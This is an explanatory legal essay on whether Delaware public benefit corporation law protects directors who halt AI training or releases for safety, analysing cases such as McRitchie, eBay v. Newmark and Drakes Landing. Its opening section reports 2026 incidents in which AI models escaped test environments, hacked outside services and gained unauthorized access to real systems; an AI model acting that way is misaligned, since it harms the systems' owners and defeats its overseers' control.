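# Public benefit corporation law and directors who halt AI development for safety

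## What directors owe stockholders, and why a pause tests it

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit Delaware corporation whose charter, its founding document, names a public benefit that the directors must weigh along with the stockholders' financial interests. Two leading AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, have this form. Both halted some of their work in 2026 for safety reasons. Such a halt can be expensive, because an unreleased model earns nothing and a competitor may sell one in the meantime. Suppose a board stops the training or release of a model because the directors think it unsafe. The shares lose value, and a stockholder sues, arguing that the directors gave away the investors' money. Would the directors win, and if so, would it be because of the PBC form or because of rules that protect every board? No court appears to have ruled on a safety pause, so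 any answer is an inference from cases about other matters, many of them takeovers and sales of companies.

### The pauses of 2026

On August 7, OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra, an unreleased model, because of the model's hacking capabilities, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could delay any release. On August 18 the company disclosed a two-week pause in training, which it said covered reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to deploy. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs continued while the largest planned ones stayed on hold. By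 September 25 OpenAI had announced a wider halt to training, evaluation and tool use in its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). On September 28 it shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, amid what CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* called security concerns. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31, Anthropic recalled three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks afterwards, along with outside hacking tests of unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of the training had since resumed.

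Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. According to Axios, it rolled back that promise in February 2026. A future halt would therefore depend largely on the judgment of its directors and managers at the time, and the law of directors' duties regulates that kind of discretion.

### Boards, duties and lawsuits

Delaware law governs because both companies are incorporated there. American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, meaning the relations among its directors, officers and stockholders, even when the company is based elsewhere, as Anthropic is in San Francisco. A statute, the Delaware General Corporation Law, sets the framework, and judges have developed the duties of directors case by case. Suits over those duties start in the Court of Chancery, a specialist court without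 juries, and appeals go to the Delaware Supreme Court.

Under section 141(a) of the statute, a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Stockholders elect the directors and vote on certain large matters but do not run the company. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to do the daily work. Officers owe duties much like the directors' and are also the company's agents. Vice Chancellor Laster of the Court of Chancery observed in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) that an agent may have to carry out a board decision he or she would not have made. On that view, a chief executive eager to release a model could not simply overrule a board that had voted to hold it back.

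Directors owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and pay attention when they make decisions, and a court will find a breach only if they were grossly negligent. The duty of loyalty concerns whose interests they serve. A director breaches it by enriching himself at the company's expense or by acting in bad faith, which in Delaware covers more than dishonesty. According to Laster, good faith requires directors of an ordinary corporation to intend to increase its value for its stockholders. So a director who takes no money and sincerely wants to protect the public can still breach the duty of loyalty.

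Delaware judges separate the standard of conduct, which describes what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, the test a judge applies to what they did. As a result, a court does not usually check directly whether directors met their duties. The usual test is the business judgment rule, a presumption that the directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. If the presumption holds, the decision stands unless it amounts to waste, a choice so one-sided or pointless that no reasonable business person could approve it. Courts defer partly because directors who feared paying personally for every loss would take too few risks. Judges review decisions more closely when they suspect mixed motives. Under "enhanced scrutiny," common in takeover fights, the directors must show that they acted reasonably. Under "entire fairness," which applies when they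 stand on both sides of a deal, they must prove that the deal was fair.

Money damages face a further barrier. Section 102(b)(7) of the statute allows a charter to excuse, or "exculpate", directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. When Meta's directors pointed to their exculpation clause in *McRitchie*, Laster answered that it would not have helped them if the plaintiff had been right about their duties, because directors who deliberately pursue the wrong objective may be acting in bad faith. Somewhat perversely, a board that halted a model after a sloppy investigation could rely on the clause, but a careful board that halted it to benefit people whose interests it was not allowed to put first might not be able to.

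If a pause cuts revenue, the corporation bears the loss, and stockholders are affected only through the price of their shares. A stockholder who sues over such a loss ordinarily brings a derivative suit, a suit on the corporation's behalf, usually against its own directors. Any damages go to the corporation. A direct suit is for an injury to the stockholder's own rights, such as interference with the right to vote.

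### The rule for an ordinary corporation

The Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *Trados* (2013) gives one of the fuller accounts of what directors must pursue when a corporation's charter names no public benefit. Holders of common stock in Trados, a software company, had challenged its sale to a buyer called SDL. After a trial, the court found that the sale was entirely fair to them and that the directors had committed no breach, as Berger (2013) reported in *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair*. The court held that the duty of loyalty requires directors to maximize the corporation's long-term value for the people who supplied its equity capital. It reasoned that directors should look far ahead because a corporation by default has no end date, and stockholders can sell their shares to someone else but ordinarily cannot withdraw their money from the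 company. Directors may consider employees, customers and the public "only instrumentally," as a means to the stockholders' benefit.

Directors have more latitude when the goal is long-term value than when it is next quarter's profit. They also do not have to follow stockholder opinion, so a pause is not a breach merely because investors, even a majority of them, are angry about it. The court in *Trados* quoted an earlier judge's remark that directors are "not thermometers" for the sentiments of stockholders, and it accepted that directors may in good faith do what they believe will benefit stockholders who disagree.

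*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, decided on April 30, 2024, is nearly the reverse of a pause case, because the stockholder complained that the directors had shown too little restraint. James McRitchie owned shares in Meta, the parent of Facebook and Instagram. He pointed to reports that Meta had kept users engaged at the expense of their safety, including internal research linking Instagram to worse body image among one in three teenage girls. He argued that sensible investors diversify, so their returns follow the economy as a whole, and directors who serve "stockholders" must therefore avoid hurting the economy even when doing so profits their own company. Laster dismissed the case, holding that directors serve stockholders as investors in that one corporation, not as owners of a portfolio or members of the public.

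That holding seems to rule out a natural defense of a pause. The defense would be that stopping a dangerous model serves every diversified investor, even if it badly hurts the company's results that year, because an AI disaster would wreck the whole stock market. In an ordinary corporation, this argument apparently fails for the same reason McRitchie's did. The directors would have to show why the disaster would be bad for their own company, which is easy enough if the company would be blamed for it but much harder for a small increase in a risk that many developers share.

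The best-known case of directors who openly put something ahead of profit is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), another Court of Chancery decision. In 2004 the auction company eBay bought 28.4% of craigslist, the classified-advertising website. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned the rest and thought of craigslist as a public service. On a single day four years later, they staggered the board elections so that eBay could no longer elect a director alone, issued stock on terms that worked against eBay, and adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill," which makes buying more shares prohibitively expensive for an unwelcome holder. At trial they said the plan would protect craigslist's values and culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy the shares from their heirs and push the site to make more money.

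Chancellor William Chandler did not accept that. He wrote that concern for others "must lead at some point to value for stockholders" and that people who choose a for-profit corporation take on the duties that come with it. He added, "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," a sentence that *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017) quotes at its start. According to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson, he rescinded the rights plan and the stock issuance but let the staggered board stand. His choice of test for each measure did much to determine the result. He applied the business judgment rule to the staggered board, enhanced scrutiny to the rights plan, and entire fairness to the stock issuance.

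*The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* reports that many commentators read the decision as settling that stockholder wealth is the only lawful aim of a for-profit company. The decision is weaker authority against a pause than that reading suggests. Chandler struck down maneuvers against a minority stockholder, under tests that put the burden on the directors. The suit did not challenge how craigslist ran its website or what it charged, and a decision to hold back a product looks much more like a pricing decision than like a poison pill.

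The Delaware Supreme Court found disloyalty toward stockholders in *Revlon* (1986), which Laster retells. The board of Revlon, a cosmetics company, had decided to sell it and then favored one bidder partly because he agreed to support the value of notes that investors held. Looking after creditors can be good business for a company that will need to borrow again. Once Revlon was up for sale, that reason disappeared, and the directors were helping the noteholders at the stockholders' expense. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives a modern example in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong man to police the public square, Gadinis says, his bid was so high that their duties would have forced them to take it.

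### How much room the rule leaves

Outside a sale of the company, directors have wide latitude to help others on the grounds that it benefits stockholders. Chandler himself wrote in *eBay v. Newmark* that under the business judgment rule the court will not question rational judgments about how helping others benefits stockholders, and he gave charitable gifts and higher wages as examples. Laster went further in *McRitchie*, writing that directors can and should consider effects on society when these bear on the firm's long-term value, since a company that becomes a "pariah" will not create durable value for its owners.

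A board that pauses a model usually has reasons of this kind. OpenAI paused training in August after its models had broken into other companies' systems. Its directors could point to possible claims by the victims, to regulators, and to business customers who might hesitate to run software with that history. Anthropic was in a similar position after its own incidents. Two or several weeks of reduced training is a small loss compared with those risks, and a court applying the business judgment rule to an ordinary corporation would very probably leave such a decision alone. The short halts of 2026 are therefore poor evidence of what the PBC form adds.

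Sometimes the law requires a halt. Delaware does not let directors break the law because the profit would exceed the fine, and Laster was emphatic that a director who knowingly has the company break the law for profit is disloyal, even if the stockholders benefit. If a board concludes that releasing a model would violate a statute, it must hold the model back, and no stockholder has a valid complaint about the lost revenue.

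*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) finds the result in *McRitchie* unsurprising but raises the concern that the decision's broad wording casts doubt on whether a board with no duty to reduce harm to outsiders may still choose to do so. The piece regards that discretion as equally settled. The concern probably makes little practical difference in most pauses, because the business and public reasons support the same decision.

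The interests of stockholders and the public can conflict, though. Suppose releasing a model would bring in $10 billion of profit. The board estimates the company's own exposure, in lawsuits, fines and lost customers, at $3 billion, and the expected harm to people who could never make the company pay, which economists call an externality, at $50 billion. Stockholders come out $7 billion ahead if the model ships, so the directors of an ordinary corporation should normally ship it. They cannot halt the release because of the $50 billion in harm to others, but they may halt it if they honestly think the company's own exposure exceeds $10 billion, and a court will not second-guess that estimate so long as it is rational.

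A well-advised board might never admit to the second reason. Its lawyers could record the pause as a response to reputational and legal risk, and that could end the case if the directors believed what they put in the minutes. Good faith depends on what they were actually trying to do, and emails, board papers and public speeches can all be evidence of that. AI executives speak unusually freely about the survival of humanity, and Newmark and Buckmaster lost their rights plan partly because they were candid about their motives. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, long insisted that stockholder welfare must be the directors' only end. Since leaving the bench, he has urged directors to use their discretion to respect other people's interests as well, provided that they also seek to advance the stockholders'. Laster notes that Strine has also called for wider use of the PBC, which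 suggests that he doesn't think this discretion is enough on its own.

The public benefit corporation form matters most when directors admit that a pause will leave stockholders worse off on balance, even in the long run, and go ahead anyway. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, made a similar point to Boston 25 News when she said that the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly."

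### The public benefit corporation and the two companies

Delaware lets founders who want directors to take the $50 billion into account write a different duty into the charter. Laster sketched several clauses in *McRitchie* that might do this in an ordinary corporation, but the PBC form comes with such a duty already in place. Delaware's legislature created the form in 2013 and made it easier to adopt or leave in 2020 by cutting the required stockholder vote from two-thirds to a simple majority. Directors of a PBC must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. A separate provision shields them from liability when they do so on an informed and disinterested basis.

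Few public companies have tried the public benefit corporation form. CNA lists the insurer Lemonade and the eyewear maker Warby Parker, and notes that Etsy, the online marketplace, cited legal uncertainty as one reason for not converting in 2017. None of these companies resembles an AI developer valued at hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

OpenAI Group PBC makes ChatGPT. Under its certificate of incorporation, dated October 28, 2025, its mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity," including through AI research that it conducts or funds. The board must consider only that mission on questions of safety and security. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints and removes the directors. The foundation, Microsoft, employees and other investors own the company's stock.

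Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a certificate of incorporation (amended May 7, 2026) that commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity." Before listing on Nasdaq on November 19, it warned investors in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public benefit, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* quotes a stronger warning, that decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests." The board of an ordinary corporation could not safely include "long-term" in that warning, because it must pursue long-term value.

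Public investors in Anthropic hold Class A shares with one vote each. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes how a company of the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote, while an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. An ordinary investor who objects to a pause therefore has little chance of voting the directors out, and the remaining options are to sell the shares or go to court.

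## The balancing duty and the first court decision on it

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law sets out the duties of a public benefit corporation's directors, and it would apply if a stockholder sued the board over a pause in AI development. Part (a) creates the balancing duty, part (b) protects directors who carry it out, and part (c) deals with conflicts of interest and personal liability.

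### Three interests and no weights

Under section 365(a), the board must manage the company "in a manner that balances" the stockholders' pecuniary interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The duty is mandatory, so a PBC board would breach it by considering only profit or by ignoring profit entirely. But the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, whether through a ranking, a formula or a minimum return for stockholders.

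In the earlier example, releasing the model would gain stockholders $7 billion and do $50 billion of harm to outsiders. PBC directors can count that harm for its own sake, but Section 365(a) doesn't require them to put the larger harm ahead of the smaller gain. A board that honestly weighed both and released the model could also fairly claim to have balanced them.

The balance includes only the financial interests of stockholders, but it includes the "best interests" of other people, a phrase broad enough to cover health, privacy or physical safety. Section 362(b) defines a public benefit as "a positive effect (or reduction of negative effects)" on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such. Avoiding harm can therefore be a public benefit in its own right, which helps a board that serves the public by not releasing something.

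Directors must decide for themselves who is "materially affected." The law firm Cooley (2026) warns that a vague or aspirational charter purpose makes it harder to show which groups a board considered. Anthropic and OpenAI both name humanity in their charters, which may be the widest group a charter could name.

### A duty that outsiders cannot enforce

Under Section 365(b), a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. If a company's model broke into a hospital's records, the hospital might sue the company under some other law, but it could not sue the directors for failing to weigh hospitals' interests. The directors must weigh outsiders' interests, but they owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders, and only stockholders with a large enough stake may sue to enforce it.

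In *Making It Easier for Directors To "Do The Right Thing"*, Strine (2014), then Delaware's chief justice, argued that the form relies on stockholders to enforce duties toward everyone else. He concluded that it needs socially responsible funds that will vote according to their long-term values instead of taking a quick profit. If a board is considering a pause, people who would lose money from it can challenge the decision in court, but those whom a release would harm cannot sue to demand a halt.

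The rest of section 365(b) is the PBC safe harbor, which is meant to deal with such attacks. It covers any decision "implicating the balance requirement." A director "will be deemed to satisfy" fiduciary duties to the corporation and the stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." None of these conditions requires the directors to have struck the right balance. If the directors meet them, a judge must leave the decision alone, even one who would have given the stockholders' losses far more weight.

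The text mentions only directors, so it is unclear whether a chief executive who halted a training run without a board vote could claim the same protection, even though officers owe much the same duties.

### Conflicts, bad faith and damages

Under Section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. Without this rule, someone could argue that directors who hold stock, as startup directors often do, fail the condition that they be disinterested, because they have a personal stake in one of the three interests and so can never balance them impartially. The issue would probably not come up much in a suit over a pause, because directors who own shares and vote for a costly halt lose money along with the other stockholders.

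The second sentence of section 365(c) matters more. Under it, if there is no conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under section 102(b)(7), which allows exculpation, or section 145, which governs when a company may reimburse its directors for legal costs and judgments. This largely removes the danger that a court would treat a careful board's halt for the public's sake as bad faith, which exculpation does not cover. At worst, the directors have breached the duty of care, and the exculpation clause covers them.

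Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), a PBC's directors had this protection only if the charter granted it. According to Fisch and Davidoff Solomon, the legislature reversed that default in the 2020 act that also made the form easier to adopt, and the governor signed the act on July 16, 2020. A charter can still remove the protection. The protection also doesn't help directors of a company whose charter has no exculpation clause, because section 365(c) only determines how such a clause applies.

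Parts (b) and (c) protect directors in different ways. A director inside the PBC safe harbor has committed no breach, so a court has nothing to remedy. If a director falls outside it, perhaps because the board was grossly careless about the facts, the director may have committed a breach but would normally owe no damages. Exculpation only limits damages, so a judge could in principle still issue an order against the decision. A stockholder who wanted a model released more than he wanted compensation might prefer such an order.

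### The rescue of MPower

These provisions went untested for thirteen years. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, write that there had been no direct case law on PBCs until July 29, 2026. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe the ruling more narrowly, as the first written decision on what PBC directors owe when control of the company changes hands. The lack of case law had become awkward, since the law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to.

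Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook (2026) issued the decision in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* The case concerned MPower Financing, a Delaware PBC that lends to international students for college or graduate school in the United States. By late 2024, MPower had issued more than $600 million in loans and seemed on its way to profitability. That October it hired an investment bank to raise up to $100 million by selling stock at more than $20 a share, but the effort failed. Its agreements with existing lenders required it to hold at least $17 million in cash by January 31, 2025, so it needed money quickly.

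Two investment funds, Tilden Park and King Street, offered MPower new financing. They already held nearly $109 million of its debt and 25.5% of its common stock, and Tilden Park had placed two directors on the board. On January 20 they proposed $15 million. On January 30, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20 million and added a right to convert the debt they already held into stock. The conversion price, eventually set at $2.25 a share, was about 85% below the $15.50 at which investors had valued the stock in July 2021. Conversion would raise the funds' stake to nearly 85% and reduce everyone else's from 74.5% to 15%.

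The board approved the terms on January 31 without making them exclusive, and Tilden Park's two directors stayed out of the vote. In February the board appointed a special committee of three disinterested directors to examine the deal. MPower's lawyers recommended a stockholder vote and the chief executive agreed, but one of Tilden Park's directors objected. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, and told Gordian to look for a similar amount of money on less dilutive terms. On March 6 the committee opened the company's records to other possible investors, who had until March 15 to make an offer. A group of existing stockholders offered to raise $20 million, but Gordian turned them down. Stockholders with more than half the stock wrote to the board to object to the deal and demand a vote, but the committee approved the deal on March 28 without holding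 one.

By then the new loan had grown to $28.125 million. The funds also gained the right to appoint seven directors, a majority of the board, and to veto new stock, new debt, mergers, bankruptcy and the hiring or firing of management.

Eleven current and former stockholders, who together held nearly 30% of the common stock, sued in August 2025. They accused the committee of breaching its duties by not looking harder for a better deal, and said Gordian had failed to approach obvious candidates such as Sallie Mae and SoFi. They also accused the funds of aiding and abetting the breach. The defendants asked Cook to dismiss the suit at the outset, when a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true and decides whether they could support a claim.

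### The best-price duty

When directors sell control of an ordinary corporation, they must seek the best price reasonably available for the stockholders. Lawyers call this the *Revlon* duty, after a 1986 case, and courts review whether directors met it under enhanced scrutiny. The parties did not seem to dispute that MPower's financing was a change of control that would have triggered *Revlon* at an ordinary corporation. They disagreed about what difference the PBC form made.

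Cook answered by separating two possible meanings of *Revlon*. It may be a standard of conduct, which requires directors to get the best price, or a standard of review, under which a judge looks more closely at a sale. He wrote that Delaware's decisions are "less than clear" on which it is. The state's Supreme Court has held that *Revlon* creates no new kind of fiduciary duty, but also that there is "only one *Revlon* duty," which is to get the best price.

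He concluded that *Revlon*, as an instruction to directors, does not bind the board of a PBC, because a board cannot focus on price alone and also balance price against two other interests, as section 365(a) requires. Even the plaintiffs accepted that the court would have to modify *Revlon* for MPower. Strine had reached the same conclusion in 2014. In a passage the opinion quotes, he explained that section 365(a) allows a board to consider which bidder would be the most responsible steward of the business, which *Revlon* does not.

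This conclusion could protect a pause indirectly. A halt that pushes down the share price makes a company cheaper to buy, and a bidder might offer a generous premium, planning to restart the work. Unlike Twitter's directors in Gadinis's example, the directors of a PBC could reject the offer if they had weighed the premium against the danger of letting the bidder have the model.

Cook suggested that a court might still review a PBC board's sale of control more closely. Under this "PBC enhanced scrutiny," the court would ask whether the directors' balancing fell outside the range of reasonableness. He reasoned that the "enormous implications" of such a sale remain when the company is a PBC, and that managers may still favor a buyer who will keep them in their jobs.

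*M&A Under Delaware's Public Benefit Corporation Statute* (Alexander and colleagues, 2014) had suggested a different kind of closer review. A court might test whether directors had obtained a reasonable total value from a sale and then defer to them, under section 365(b), on how to divide it between the stockholders and the public. The approach in *Drakes Landing* could be more intrusive, because a judge would examine the balancing itself. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that some practitioners had hoped the PBC form would be a built-in defense against unwanted buyers, which they call a "sweet pill." For people who use a mission as cover to protect themselves, the *Drakes Landing* approach would make that defense weaker than those practitioners had hoped.

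The vice chancellor left open the possibility of PBC enhanced scrutiny. He added in a footnote that the plaintiffs would almost certainly have lost under it too, because they had not tried to allege that the committee balanced interests unreasonably.

### How the safe harbor ended the case

The claim against the committee failed because of section 365(b). Cook placed the burden on the plaintiffs to allege facts suggesting that the committee did not meet the conditions of the PBC safe harbor. He relied by analogy on *Ayers v. Foley*, a 2026 case about section 144, a different safe harbor for deals in which directors or controlling stockholders have a conflict. The burden probably made a difference. The plaintiffs had argued that the safe harbor was unavailable because nothing in the record showed any balancing, and Cook treated that as an attempt to make the defendants prove their innocence.

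The plaintiffs conceded that all three committee members were disinterested and independent, so the remaining question was whether they were informed. The statute does not define "informed", and Cook gave the word its ordinary meaning. Delaware law already expects directors to gather all material information reasonably available before they decide. The difficulty was how closely a judge should review whether they had done so. Under the business judgment rule, a plaintiff must show gross negligence, which for directors means something close to recklessness. Under enhanced scrutiny, it is enough that the directors' efforts fell outside the range of reasonableness.

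Cook called the choice between the two standards an "interesting question" but did not decide it, because the plaintiffs lost under either. They had told him at the hearing that they had no facts to show gross negligence. Under enhanced scrutiny, he reasoned, a plaintiff has to allege that PBC directors failed to inform themselves about all three interests, because they must consider all three. The complaint attacked only the search for other investors, which concerned the stockholders' money, and did not allege that the committee had neglected the students or anyone else. The plaintiffs later argued in a brief that no balancing had occurred, but a plaintiff cannot add allegations to a complaint in a brief, and Cook found the argument conclusory anyway.

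The last condition of section 365(b) is that the decision not be one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This, he wrote, "sounds in waste." He cited a 1993 case, *Glazer v. Zapata*, in which the court described waste as an exchange so one-sided that no business person of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company had received adequate consideration. Waste is very hard to prove in Delaware, because the company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave." MPower got cash that it badly needed, and the plaintiffs had not alleged waste.

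Reading the last condition as waste makes the PBC safe harbor very strong. The statutory phrase could have supported a test of whether the decision was sensible, which would have invited arguments about how much a public benefit is worth. However, section 365(b) refers to a "person" where *Glazer* refers to a "business person," and, unlike *Glazer*, it does not mention consideration. Cook did not comment on these differences. If they matter, they probably help directors, because a person who is not thinking only as a business person may approve of spending that would look absurd in purely financial terms.

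The claim against the funds also failed, because the committee had satisfied its duties under section 365(b) and there was no breach for the funds to aid. Cook contrasted section 365(b) with exculpation and section 144, which limit what a plaintiff can recover from directors but may leave a breach in place for which an outsider is liable. The law firm Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) highlights this broader protection as a consideration in planning deals. The protection could also matter if investors accused an outside safety adviser of pushing the board into a pause.

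He dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs could not repair their complaint and file it again.

### Holding and remark

Parts of the opinion differ in authority. Cook held that these plaintiffs did not allege enough to defeat the PBC safe harbor, so both of their claims failed. He reached that result partly by reading the last condition as waste. The result did not depend on his suggestion of PBC enhanced scrutiny, and he said explicitly that he did not need to decide whether it applied.

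Lawyers disagree about his conclusion on the best-price duty. Cooley describes it as a holding, as do Greco and Guarnera. Morrison Foerster counters that the court did not rely on its conclusions about *Revlon*, and that they do not bind future courts. Morrison Foerster seems right, because a director who satisfies section 365(b) has satisfied his duties whatever *Revlon* requires. The disagreement may have little practical effect, since it is hard to see how another judge could read section 365(a) and still order a PBC's directors to consider only price.

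Cook's discussion of bad faith is also dictum. The committee had raised two further defenses, section 144 and the exculpation clause in MPower's charter, and Cook wrote that he would almost certainly have dismissed the claim on either. He thought a plaintiff might conceivably show bad faith by alleging that directors "utterly failed to attempt to" balance the three interests, but noted that section 365(c) seems to prevent even that allegation from defeating exculpation when there is no conflict of interest.

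Section 365(c) does not make clear whether the entire board must be free of conflicts or only the directors who made the decision. If the entire board must be, the others could lose this protection because of a single conflicted director who took no part in the vote. The MPower defendants had not relied on section 365(c), so the question stayed open. A company that plans to use the provision after a pause would be wise to assume that the entire board must be free of conflicts.

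### A business judgment rule in the statute

Strine described section 365(b) in his 2014 article as the business judgment rule in statutory form. He wrote that the rule would protect a board's good-faith balancing of all the interests, and that section 365 "makes explicit" that it does. Greco and Guarnera read *Drakes Landing* the same way. They call the section a "statutory business judgment rule" that protects informed and disinterested directors unless they commit waste.

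Cook was more guarded and did not take a side. He cited the passage from Strine as support for what "others may say" against applying enhanced scrutiny to the word "informed." Strine's reading is probably right for most decisions outside a sale of the company, because nothing would trigger enhanced scrutiny of them.

If that is right, PBC directors get roughly the same deference as other directors, but the statute also gives them permission to say why they acted. In an ordinary corporation, a board that announces it has put the public ahead of the stockholders helps a plaintiff overcome the business judgment rule's presumption. A PBC board that says it gave up profit to protect the public is describing a choice that section 365(a) allows.

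Section 365(b) doesn't match the business judgment rule exactly. Strine wrote of "good faith" balancing, but the section does not list good faith among its conditions. The legislature expressly included good faith in section 144, so directors could argue that its omission from section 365(b) makes their motives irrelevant once they are informed and have no conflict. A judge might be reluctant to agree, at least where the balancing was a sham. The court did not have to address the point because nobody had properly alleged bad faith against MPower's committee.

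### Criticism and limits

The early commentary comes mainly from law firms that advise companies and boards, and most of it welcomes the ruling. Morrison Foerster comes closest to criticizing it. Under the ruling, a plaintiff must allege that directors were ignorant of all three interests, and the firm notes that the reasoning suggests a director could defend himself by showing that he had considered any one of them. That would be strange, because a board that considered only one interest had nothing to balance it against. If the rule were applied literally to a pause, stockholders would lose even if they proved that the directors never asked what the halt would cost, as long as the directors had studied the danger to the public.

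On a milder reading, a complaint must at least address all three interests, because whether the directors made a reasonable effort depends on everything they had to weigh. This reading would have been enough to dispose of the MPower complaint, which according to Morrison Foerster used the words "public benefit" once, to describe what kind of company MPower was. The rule also rests on the assumption that enhanced scrutiny applies, so a later judge reviewing an ordinary business decision for gross negligence would not need it.

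Better-prepared plaintiffs will probably do better than these did. As Cooley puts it, MPower won because the plaintiffs never alleged a failure to balance; the record did not show that the committee had balanced anything. Cook twice criticized them for not using section 220, which lets stockholders inspect a company's books and records before they sue. The next group will probably ask for the minutes first. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another firm that approves of the decision, warns that PBC status is "not a free pass" and tells directors to keep a clear record that they considered the relevant interests.

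The decision also has limited authority. One trial judge wrote it, and the Delaware Supreme Court had not interpreted section 365 at the time. He ruled on the complaint alone. The plaintiffs conceded the question of independence, which is often the hardest-fought issue in a suit against directors. Had they shown that the committee was conflicted, the PBC safe harbor would have been unavailable, and the judge might have had to decide whether the deal was entirely fair. Horton's *Terra Incognita* examines what fairness means when directors must serve more than the stockholders, a question that *Drakes Landing* leaves open.

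The facts also differ from those of a pause in AI development. MPower's committee approved a harsh deal because the company was short of cash, and the directors of an ordinary corporation might well have done the same for the sake of their stockholders. Nobody claimed that the committee had accepted a worse price to help students. The court protected directors who had a duty to balance, but it has not yet ruled on directors who openly gave up stockholders' money for a public benefit.

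## Applying the test to a decision to halt training or release

This example shows how section 365(b) would probably apply to directors who openly gave up stockholders' money for a public benefit. Suppose a Delaware PBC with Anthropic's finances postpones its next training run for six months because its directors think its models are improving faster than its staff can make them safe. It keeps selling its existing models. The board announces that the delay will cost stockholders money, even in the long run, and that protecting the public is worth the cost. If stockholders sued the directors of an ordinary corporation over such a decision, the directors could lose because of that announcement.

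### What six months would cost

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third, when it made an operating loss of $567 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* cites these figures from the amended prospectus that the company filed in November. At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to a passage of the original prospectus that the newsletter thezvi quotes. It has also promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*.

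Many of those bills would continue during a pause. Under its agreements with SpaceXAI, for example, Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the computing capacity is available, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says should happen in December 2026. Six months at that rate comes to $18.6 billion. Anthropic's income depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors that slow growth could therefore strain its cash and raise the risk of default under its financing agreements.

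The company could still afford the pause. Its cash and short-term investments would cover the $70 billion and leave about $62 billion for wages and other expenses, even if no customer paid anything for a year. It could also move some of its training machines to serving customers and rent less computing capacity. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss largely on $5 billion of capacity secured through expensive short-term commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*.

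Lost growth would probably cost the company more than idle machines. Revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. If a halt kept revenue flat for two quarters when it would otherwise have grown at that rate, the company would forgo about $27 billion. That estimate is high, because such growth rarely lasts and delaying a model reduces sales only from its planned release date. Stockholders could lose far more on paper. Before the listing, estimates of Anthropic's value ran as high as $2 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). At that value, a 10% fall in the share price would cost them $200 billion.

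### What the board would need on record

If directors were sued over a pause, a judge would probably find them uninformed only if they were grossly negligent, because a pause does not by itself trigger enhanced scrutiny. Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to inform themselves about each of the three interests throughout the process and to record this in minutes and board papers.

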